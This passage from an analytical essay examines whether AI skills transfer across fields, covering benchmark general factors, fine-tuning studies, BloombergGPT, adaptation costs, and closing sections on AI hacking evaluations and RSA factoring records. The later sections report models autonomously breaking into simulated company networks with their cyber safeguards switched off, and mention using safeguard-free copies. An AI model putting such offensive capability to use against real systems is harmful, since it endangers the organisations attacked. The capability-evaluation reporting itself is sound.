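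A share as high as 82 per cent means that a model's overall level predicts its score on any one of these tests well, but the best model overall doesn't necessarily lead on every test. D's average is 20 points higher than C's, but C is better at coding.

A high share of variation explained by a general factor doesn't show what causes that factor. If a school gave the same exams to seven-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds, it would find a strong general factor because the older pupils would do better in every subject, even if geography lessons did nothing to improve algebra.

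### What the real scores look like

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component of the scores, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

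Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This regularity let Ruan and colleagues predict, from models weaker than GPT-3.5, how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that take many steps. But it also means that some of the 80 per cent comes from the mix of model sizes in their sample, since large models beat small ones at nearly everything.

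The research organisation Epoch AI has a larger and newer collection of scores. It combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a method from educational testing to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent, and one for which α(C − D) is 2 should score 88 per cent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known results, then scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks.

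The index assumes a single general ability, so it can't test whether one exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this with a principal component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. That share is well below the 80 per cent of 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean models have become more specialised, because Epoch used more varied benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores. Its benchmarks included video questions and work on a computer desktop.

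The second component, which was only borderline statistically significant, gave positive weights to tests of office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to video questions and very hard mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

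Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found this pattern in most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. Either transfer from other fields or extra investment in mathematics could have caused this.

A capability lead is a comparison between a few recent models at the top, so differences like these matter more to it than the general factor does. Epoch AI also measured how similarly its benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Both figures are high, but models released years apart will finish in the same order on almost any test,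 and Epoch notes that a wide range of release dates pushes the figures up.

Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*. They gave six older models 1,000 questions from the American bar exam and 240 problems in logic and probability. Within each model, they found no significant correlation between legal and general reasoning, and they concluded that the two abilities were disconnected. But testing whether a lead carries over requires comparing different models, and across the six, the average scores for law and general reasoning correlate at about 0.83. Six models are too few to prove much, but this result does not support the idea that the skills are separate.

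### The same model, two years behind

The general factor compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to use. To assess that, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine benchmarks and used a different method for Tesla's self-driving software.

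Time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put this skill about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. The measure didn't work for video questions, because longer videos were hardly more difficult for the models.

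A developer could therefore lead every rival in both coding and computer use and still have a product that customers would trust with only one of the two. METR's trend lines also follow whichever model held the record in each field, so they don't show that one developer led in all of them.

METR has not repeated the full comparison on 2026 models. Its main task set, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has become too easy, and since May 2026 METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

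### Does training in one field raise another?

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because their customers want models that do many things. To tell these apart, researchers can train a model in one field and test it in another.

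Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own attempts, and the procedure made attempts with the right answer more likely. These are the average scores, in per cent:

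| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both greatly improved performance in mathematics. But supervised fine-tuning more than halved scores on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, while reinforcement learning raised them. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 existing models. They attribute this to reinforcement learning using text the model already tends to produce, which disturbs the rest of the network less. Consistent with this, they found that reinforcement learning changed the models' internal activity and choice of words less than supervised fine-tuning did.

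About two-thirds of the average gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. That jump may be so large partly because the original model had trouble giving answers in the required form. The coding score rose less, from 29.7 to 40.6, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9.

A follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), shows that the result also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both the Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 of the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

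Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The model improves on tasks in other fields that need a strategy training has made more likely, and gets worse on tasks that need one training has suppressed.

### Why legal training improved mathematics

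Reinforcement learning on legal tasks has also improved models' scores in mathematics. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built models for Chinese law from Qwen3 base models. They trained the models first on a mixture of legal and general text, then on worked legal reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on legal tasks alone, such as reciting statutes and predicting judgments. That last stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, from 65.6 to 73.2 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 61.0 to 63.8 per cent, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 26.8 to 33.6 per cent.

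Li and colleagues called this their most surprising finding and attributed it to the strict logic that law and mathematics share. Their experiment can't confirm that explanation, because they did not give another copy of the model the same amount of reinforcement learning on something unrelated to law.

In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. Training on mathematics raised the score on MATH500, a mathematics test, by 25.7 percentage points, while training on logic, science and puzzles raised it by 24.2, 20.8 and 18.2 points respectively. But training on mathematics raised the logic score only from 21 to 30 per cent, while training on logic raised it to 98 per cent. Training on any field other than puzzles raised the puzzle score by less than four points.

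Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, so that almost any later training helped it use what it had learned. The results of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

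This makes the LegalOne result weaker evidence of general transfer. Mathematical skill seems unusually easy to improve, whatever the training. A government hoping to benefit from commercial AI needs transfer in the other direction, from fields that public text covers well to fields it rarely covers. Much secret military work is probably more like Yang's puzzles than like mathematics in this respect.

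Training a model in one field can also make it worse in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent. On simple arithmetic problems, a version of LegalOne's smallest model that was first trained on legal and general text scored 49 per cent, while one that skipped that stage scored 63 per cent.

Transfer looks more promising in work with many steps. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks with Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One benchmark consists of software projects that take several hours, far longer than anything in the training, and the model completed five of 20, up from one. It seemed to have learned how to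 carry a job through to the end rather than new facts about any field. That habit could also be useful to a military planner, though the study did not test it so far from software.

### How far the pattern reaches

Much of the general factor may come from laboratories training models in each field separately. Epoch points out that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if training in one field reliably improved the rest. The experiments show that training in one field can help in others, since mathematics training improved other skills in some models. But this transfer was too uneven to explain why scores rise together so regularly.

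If businesses also want a skill, it makes little difference to a government whether a model was trained in it directly or gained it from training in other fields. A developer that pays to teach its model contract law also makes it more useful to a defence ministry's lawyers. But few businesses need a model that can recognise a submarine from its sound. In fields like that, a government needs skills from other fields to carry over, or it has to pay for the training itself.

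The format of the tests may also exaggerate the general factor. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained problems with answers a computer can check, so a model that has learned to handle this format has an advantage on all of them. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. But format can't be the whole explanation, because training on mathematics hardly helped with Yang's logic and puzzle tests, which also had answers a computer could check.

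The biggest gap is in subject matter. The twelve benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's first component cover subjects such as science, mathematics, programming and games, but not military planning or intelligence analysis. Epoch's general index also contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate index for hacking and defence. METR reports a similar gap for civilian work in its own comparison, which mostly omits the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

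### A fair test

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what developers have trained on. Intelligence agencies and armed forces are better placed, because their archives should contain old problems with known answers that have never been public. An agency could test models on a few hundred past cases in which analysts had to work out from fragments of information what a foreign army was preparing to do, leaving out any that a model could solve by remembering the news.

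The agency would then give the tasks to several leading models released within a few months of each other, so that age and size could not decide the result. Before seeing any answers, it would write down the ranking it expected based on the models' commercial scores. Experienced analysts would grade the work without knowing which model had produced it. If the models ranked in the expected order across several kinds of task, a buyer could reasonably use the commercial ranking to choose a model for secret work.

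Even that would not show whether skill in one field had transferred to another or the developer had paid to train the model in both. To find out, the agency would need to train copies of the same model, some on commercial coding and others for just as long on something irrelevant, and test them all on the secret cases. It should repeat the experiment with models from at least two developers, because the same mathematics problems had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma.

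## BloombergGPT and the cost of adapting a general model

When a skill doesn't carry over to a new field, adapting the model can take anything from an afternoon of rewriting instructions to training a new model from scratch. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news to banks and investors, trained a new model called BloombergGPT. Within months, a general-purpose model did better on most of the same public tests.

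### Bloomberg's model

Bloomberg had better data for training a financial language model than almost anyone, because its analysts had been collecting and checking financial documents for forty years. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe turning part of that archive into 363 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) of company filings, news, press releases and financial web pages. They added 345 billion tokens of general text so that the model would also handle ordinary language well.

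The model had 50.6 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it on 512 Nvidia A100 chips for about 53 days, or about 650,000 chip-hours (512 × 53 × 24). It stopped after 569 billion tokens, when the model's predictions of unseen text were no longer improving. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper from an open-source finance project, put the cost at $2.67 million, which excludes salaries and the forty years Bloomberg spent collecting data.

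Bloomberg compared BloombergGPT with three general models of the same generation, and the financial training data clearly helped. The largest of the three, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and had taken more than twice as much compute to train, but it averaged 54 points on five public finance tests, while BloombergGPT averaged 63. On Bloomberg's private tests of whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country, BloombergGPT averaged 62 and the best of the general models averaged 36.

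In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) then gave the public tests to OpenAI's general models. The table compares their GPT-4 results with Bloomberg's figures and with those of small models trained for one task each. The first row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the others give F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses.

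| Task | BloombergGPT | Best of Bloomberg's three general models | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company earnings | 43 | 36 | 76 | 61 |
| Sentiment towards a company or topic | 75 | 53 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 50 | 86 | 84 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 | 83 |

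GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Li and colleagues used a version of the headline test with six labels instead of Bloomberg's nine. OpenAI also has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which may have included some of the test questions. These issues could more easily explain the four-point gap on headlines than the 33-point gap on earnings. Li and colleagues suggest that the general models may have won because they were larger.

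Wayne Barlow, who runs Bloomberg's Terminal products, told A-Team Insight that BloombergGPT was a research model and "not used at all in any of our products". The company instead combines commercial models, open-weight models and its own small models.

### Finance models in 2026

Finance models have since become cheaper to make, because developers now usually start from an open-weight general model. Finance models still score lower than general ones. In *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), the best finance model averaged 35.7 per cent, 5.6 points below Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. The best open-weight general model, which was much larger, averaged 53.3 per cent.

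Part of the reason is that specialised models soon become outdated. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model, scored 15.8 per cent, better than the Qwen2.5 model it was built on. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40 per cent with no finance training, a larger gain than specialising had brought.

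*InvestPhilBench* (2026) reports that, across this research, adapting a model to finance generally helps a lot with classifying text and judging sentiment but does not close the gap with the best general models on complex reasoning.

The general models cannot yet do all of a financial analyst's work reliably. Two separate benchmarks published in 2026 are called *FrontierFinance*. The April benchmark set long financial-modelling jobs, and the best AI agents extracted data well but did not produce work reliable enough to send to a client. The August benchmark covered investment research, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 46.4 per cent, close to the best closed models, at less than a quarter of their cost.

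A rival country could download a model like that, but it might not do equally well in every area of finance. *JFinBench* (2026) tested models on 321 questions from Japanese professional exams in subjects such as tax law and auditing. Its results suggest that open-weight models have nearly caught up in the fields developers care about most, such as coding, but not in specialised ones such as Japanese finance.

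### Six ways to adapt a model

Writing a better prompt is the cheapest method because it requires no training. Li and colleagues raised GPT-4's score on questions about company accounts from 69 to 78 per cent by having it set out its reasoning first. A prompt can also supply missing knowledge. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in tables of financial indicators with 70 per cent accuracy when the prompt included accounting hints, and 38 per cent without them. But someone who knows accounting has to write the hints, and the user pays to process them with every request.

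With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This suits facts that change often or that the developer never saw. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) point out in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* that reliability then depends on the search, because if the program finds the wrong passage, the model will quote it accurately.

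Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheapest common form of fine-tuning. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every number in such a matrix, W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a small correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W.

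Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) identifies two conditions under which this small correction works as well as full fine-tuning. Developers must apply it to all the model's layers, not just some, as many had done, and it must have enough parameters to hold what the model learns from the training data. LoRA met the second condition on small and medium-sized datasets, but it learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for it. In some tests, it also did worse when the model processed many examples at once.

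Reinforcement learning needs little of this capacity. A model that gets one score at the end of each attempt learns roughly one bit per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 correction to that model, with three million parameters, matched full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, because the computer has to store several extra values for every parameter. LoRA takes only slightly more chips than running the model. One server can also hold many LoRA corrections for the same model, so an organisation could keep a separate one for each department.

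Continued pretraining goes further and resumes the original next-token training on a large body of text from one field. For example, the developers of Open-FinLLMs trained Meta's Llama 3 on 52 billion tokens of financial text, then trained one version on 573,000 examples of financial instructions (Djagba and Younoussi Saley, 2025, *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications*). LoRA is a poor substitute at this scale. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using up to about 20 billion tokens. The model learned less with LoRA but kept more of what it already knew.

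The sixth method is reinforcement learning in a simulated workplace with files, tools and a way to score the model's attempts. A short run with LoRA can use less computing than continued pretraining, but developers first have to build the workplace and the scoring. Scoring is easier to build for programming, where automatic tests already exist for much of the code, than for intelligence assessments, for which no automatic test of quality exists.

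### How a larger model replaces scarce data

An agency may have only a small archive in the field it cares about. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far pretraining can make up for that. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and others on ordinary text first and Python afterwards. They then calculated how much more Python the first group would have needed to predict unseen Python as well as the second. When Python was scarce, the results closely followed a simple law:

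D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

- D_T is the "effective data transferred", the extra Python, in characters, that a model of the same size would have needed without pretraining.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position.
- k, α and β are constants that depend on the model design and the two kinds of data. For text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

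Suppose a developer has 300,000 characters of Python, perhaps 10,000 short lines, and a model with 100 million parameters. D_T is then 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 100,000,000^0.38, or about 200 million characters. Pretraining on text therefore helps the model as much as an extra 200 million characters of Python would, which is nearly 700 times what the developer has.

Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, to about 480 million characters. To get the same D_T from the smaller model, the developer would need about 39 million characters of Python, 130 times the original amount. Hernandez and colleagues round this to a rule that a tenfold increase in model size has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in data.

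The content of the pretraining data also matters. When half of the data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the example, this raises the smaller model's D_T to about 770 million characters, a larger gain than from making the model ten times bigger. A government whose field resembles something in commercial training data can therefore expect more from a general model.

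The law helps explain why a small archive is more useful with a larger model, but it comes from one pair of data types and from models far smaller than today's. It describes how well a model predicts text, not how useful the model is. It also breaks down when field data is plentiful. In that case, small models trained first on ordinary text did worse than models trained only on Python, perhaps because the earlier training had made them harder to retrain.

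*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes another formula for the prediction error: (G + A·p^−α)·f^−β + E. Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are newly fitted constants. More pretraining cannot bring the first term below G·f^−β, so in a field where G is large, reducing the error much requires more data from that field.

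### The arithmetic of adaptation

A standard estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. Training uses each parameter about three times per token, once to make the prediction and twice to work out the correction. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes about six operations per parameter for each token.

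Pretraining a 50-billion-parameter model on BloombergGPT's 569 billion tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 569 billion, or about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. Bloomberg reported 2.36 × 10^23, mainly because it recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, which adds about a third. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, enough to fill several hundred books, takes 3 × 10^19 operations, about 1/5,700 of the calculated pretraining figure.

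At the price that *FinGPT* estimated for Bloomberg's run, one pass through those 100 million tokens would cost about $470. LoRA would cut the arithmetic by nearly a third. Without LoRA, the ratio of pretraining compute to adaptation compute depends only on the two token counts, because the model's size cancels out. According to Thinking Machines Lab, developers now pretrain leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. At 20 trillion, pretraining would take 200,000 times as much compute as adaptation. Export controls could therefore keep a country from buying enough chips to pretrain such a model but still leave it with enough to adapt one.

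### Where specialised training still wins

The case for general models is weakest where the data isn't text. *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (Wu, Mikuni and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which pretraining on two million medical ultrasound images produced a better medical model than pretraining on 140 million everyday photographs. In the paper's own experiments, models estimated the original mass of small galaxies from the streams of stars the galaxies left behind. Models pretrained on simulated particle collisions did best when there were only 24 examples to learn from, but with 600 examples, models of the same design did about equally well regardless of their pretraining. A model pretrained on data from another field may therefore help a navy that has a few dozen sonar recordings of a new submarine, but a navy with thousands might do as well without one.

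A specialist model can also do better on rare vocabulary. Bloomberg tested whether models could match company names in a text to their stock-market symbols. BloombergGPT averaged 65, while the best of the three general models averaged 59. BloombergGPT's lead in predicting text was largest on company filings, which are usually PDF documents that general training sets leave out. Nobody has published GPT-4's results on these private tests, so the advantage may have been as short-lived as the others.

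Small models trained for one labelling task have done better against GPT-4. The best model at finding names in financial agreements was a conditional random field, a much older and simpler statistical method, which scored 83 to GPT-4's 57. It had been trained on similar agreements, and when Li and colleagues used a version trained on general text, the score fell to 17. Like Maven's detectors, it was good at one job in one setting. The headline classifier that beat GPT-4 was a version of BERT, a Google model with at most 340 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

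Organisations with confidential data often need a model that runs on their own machines. In 2023, Alberta's public health service told employees not to enter confidential information into unapproved AI programs such as ChatGPT. But a small local model does not have to be specialised.

### Medical models that lost to general ones

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, tested 17 models small enough for hospital hardware, and the general models outperformed the medical ones. Some of the medical models did not make a fair comparison, because they were built to simplify text or to recognise Chinese medical terms. A better comparison is between Llama-3-8B and a version of it tuned for medicine. The general model scored 59.7 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and the medical version scored 57.2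 per cent. The general model also scored slightly higher on two other sets of questions, while the medical version was very slightly better at handling research abstracts.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text, handled medical jargon no better than the general model, although this is where a medical model should do best. The general model scored 76.1 per cent and UltraMedical 74.1 at choosing the right definition of a term, a difference that could be due to chance. At deciding whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon, the general model scored 58.8 per cent and UltraMedical 53.1.

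UltraMedical was also overconfident. It was wrong in 368 cases where the general model was right, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. Keng and Sun found that the two models stored information about jargon in much the same places. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened the parts that favoured the answer "jargon", without adding much understanding.

These results mean that a hospital or an army can't assume that a model fine-tuned for its field is better than the general model it came from. They don't prove that fine-tuning is useless in medicine, because a better training method might have produced better medical models.

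### What the money goes on

An organisation has to test both models to find out which is better, and testing takes experts. For the August *FrontierFinance*, finance professionals wrote 220 tasks and 11,543 criteria for grading them, about 52 per task. Eleven professionals produced the 8,281 questions and answers about company accounts on which GPT-4 improved with better prompts. For its private sentiment tests, Bloomberg had two people label every example and a third settle any disagreement.

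Training examples can cost just as much. Suppose an agency needs 10,000 worked examples, and each takes an expert half an hour at $100 an hour. The examples would cost $500,000, about a thousand times the $470 of computing in the earlier calculation. If the material is secret, the experts also need security clearances, and the number of cleared experts won't grow because chips get cheaper.

Good examples and tests, unlike a fine-tuned model, keep much of their value when a better general model appears. The agency can repeat the training on the new model for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and check the result against the same tests. Bloomberg's archive has also kept its value. The DESK's *Bloomberg Terminal gains conversational AI interface* describes ASKB, an assistant that uses several commercial and open-weight models to answer customers' questions from Bloomberg's documents and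 data. Competitors can rent or download many of the same models, but they would have to build or buy a similar archive.

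## From coding and mathematics to hacking and codebreaking

Bloomberg could add an archive that general models lacked, but hackers need less special data because much of their work consists of reading unfamiliar code, writing small programs and fixing them when they fail. Businesses already pay AI developers for models that do this well. Codebreaking draws on mathematics, another skill in which developers compete. A computer can also check whether a break-in or a decryption has worked, so developers can train and test models on such tasks without paying experts to grade every answer.

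If commercial skills carry over to any secret work, they should carry over to hacking and codebreaking. General benchmarks contain almost no security tests, so the evidence has to come from other sources, which produced a lot of it in 2026.

### The British network tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the government. To measure hacking ability, it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. A complete attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test hacking skills one at a time and which no model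 could solve before April 2025.

The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and AISI had left a route through it for models to find. Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic soon lost its sole lead when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

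AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time AISI did not plant an attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. The table compares these results with those from the earlier range, including those of a newer version of Mythos Preview described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

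| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

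An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model may not always succeed, even though it won twelve times out of twelve. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would win twelve in a row about one time in 20. But luck can't explain the difference between the model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July. AISI thinks Sol might have got in with more time or different instructions, though.

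The security company Irregular found a similar jump on a different set of problems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, more than double the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. GPT-6 Astra still failed 62 per cent of the challenges.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. It had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have been detected. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though still no login details. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one of Windows' built-in protections was off, that the software lacked recent security updates, and that the goal was narrow. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users,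 so an attacker had less to search but also fewer ways in.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a paying customer could do. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards them as "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

The way the models worked is as relevant to transfer as their score. AISI gave them only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. Programmers and scientists also work this way, and both Astra models are general-purpose models that OpenAI sells for ordinary work. An agency with a copy free of safeguards would have had to pay little beyond the $168. However, the test can't separate skills that came from commercial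 coding from any that OpenAI taught with security exercises. That would require removing the security material from training.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did something close to this. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

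The full improvement over the predecessor would have been 57.5 points (90.5 − 33). With the material removed, it was 48 points (81 − 33), about 83 per cent of the full gain (48 ÷ 57.5).

That percentage slightly overstates how much of the gain the filtered model kept, because points near the top of a test are harder to win. Moonshot's filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores can correct for this. Its α(C − D) term equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. The three scores convert to −0.71 for the predecessor, 1.45 with the filter and 2.25 without it. On this scale, the filtered model kept 2.16 ÷ 2.96, or 73 per cent, of the gain over the predecessor.

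Either figure suggests that most of the new hacking skill did not depend on the text that Moonshot removed. I think that part of the skill most likely came from getting better at coding in general, but the comparison leaves too much unresolved to establish this.

The predecessor, Kimi K3, is a poor baseline, since Moonshot may have changed much else between the two models. A filter aimed at attacks may also leave in articles on how to repair flaws, which usually explain the flaws too. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Moonshot used such outputs for K3.1 Pro too, some of the skill could have come from another company's model. But if the filter threw out good general code along with the attacks, the lower score would understate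 how much carries over.

Kimi K3's results suggest that skill at coding does not automatically bring skill at hacking. It did nearly as well as the best closed models at investment research, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in British and American tests of hacking. A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of one model without any security material, giving only one of them extra practice in ordinary programming, and comparing their hacking scores.

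### Two factoring records in 16 days

Codebreaking is a purer example of programming skill put to another use. RSA, one of the oldest systems for protecting data online, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is far easier than recovering them from their product. With a little patience, anyone can find that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but RSA keys use a product hundreds of digits long. Whoever factors it can read the messages or forge the signatures that the key protects.

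Until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits (binary digits) long, a record set in 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and did the work on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

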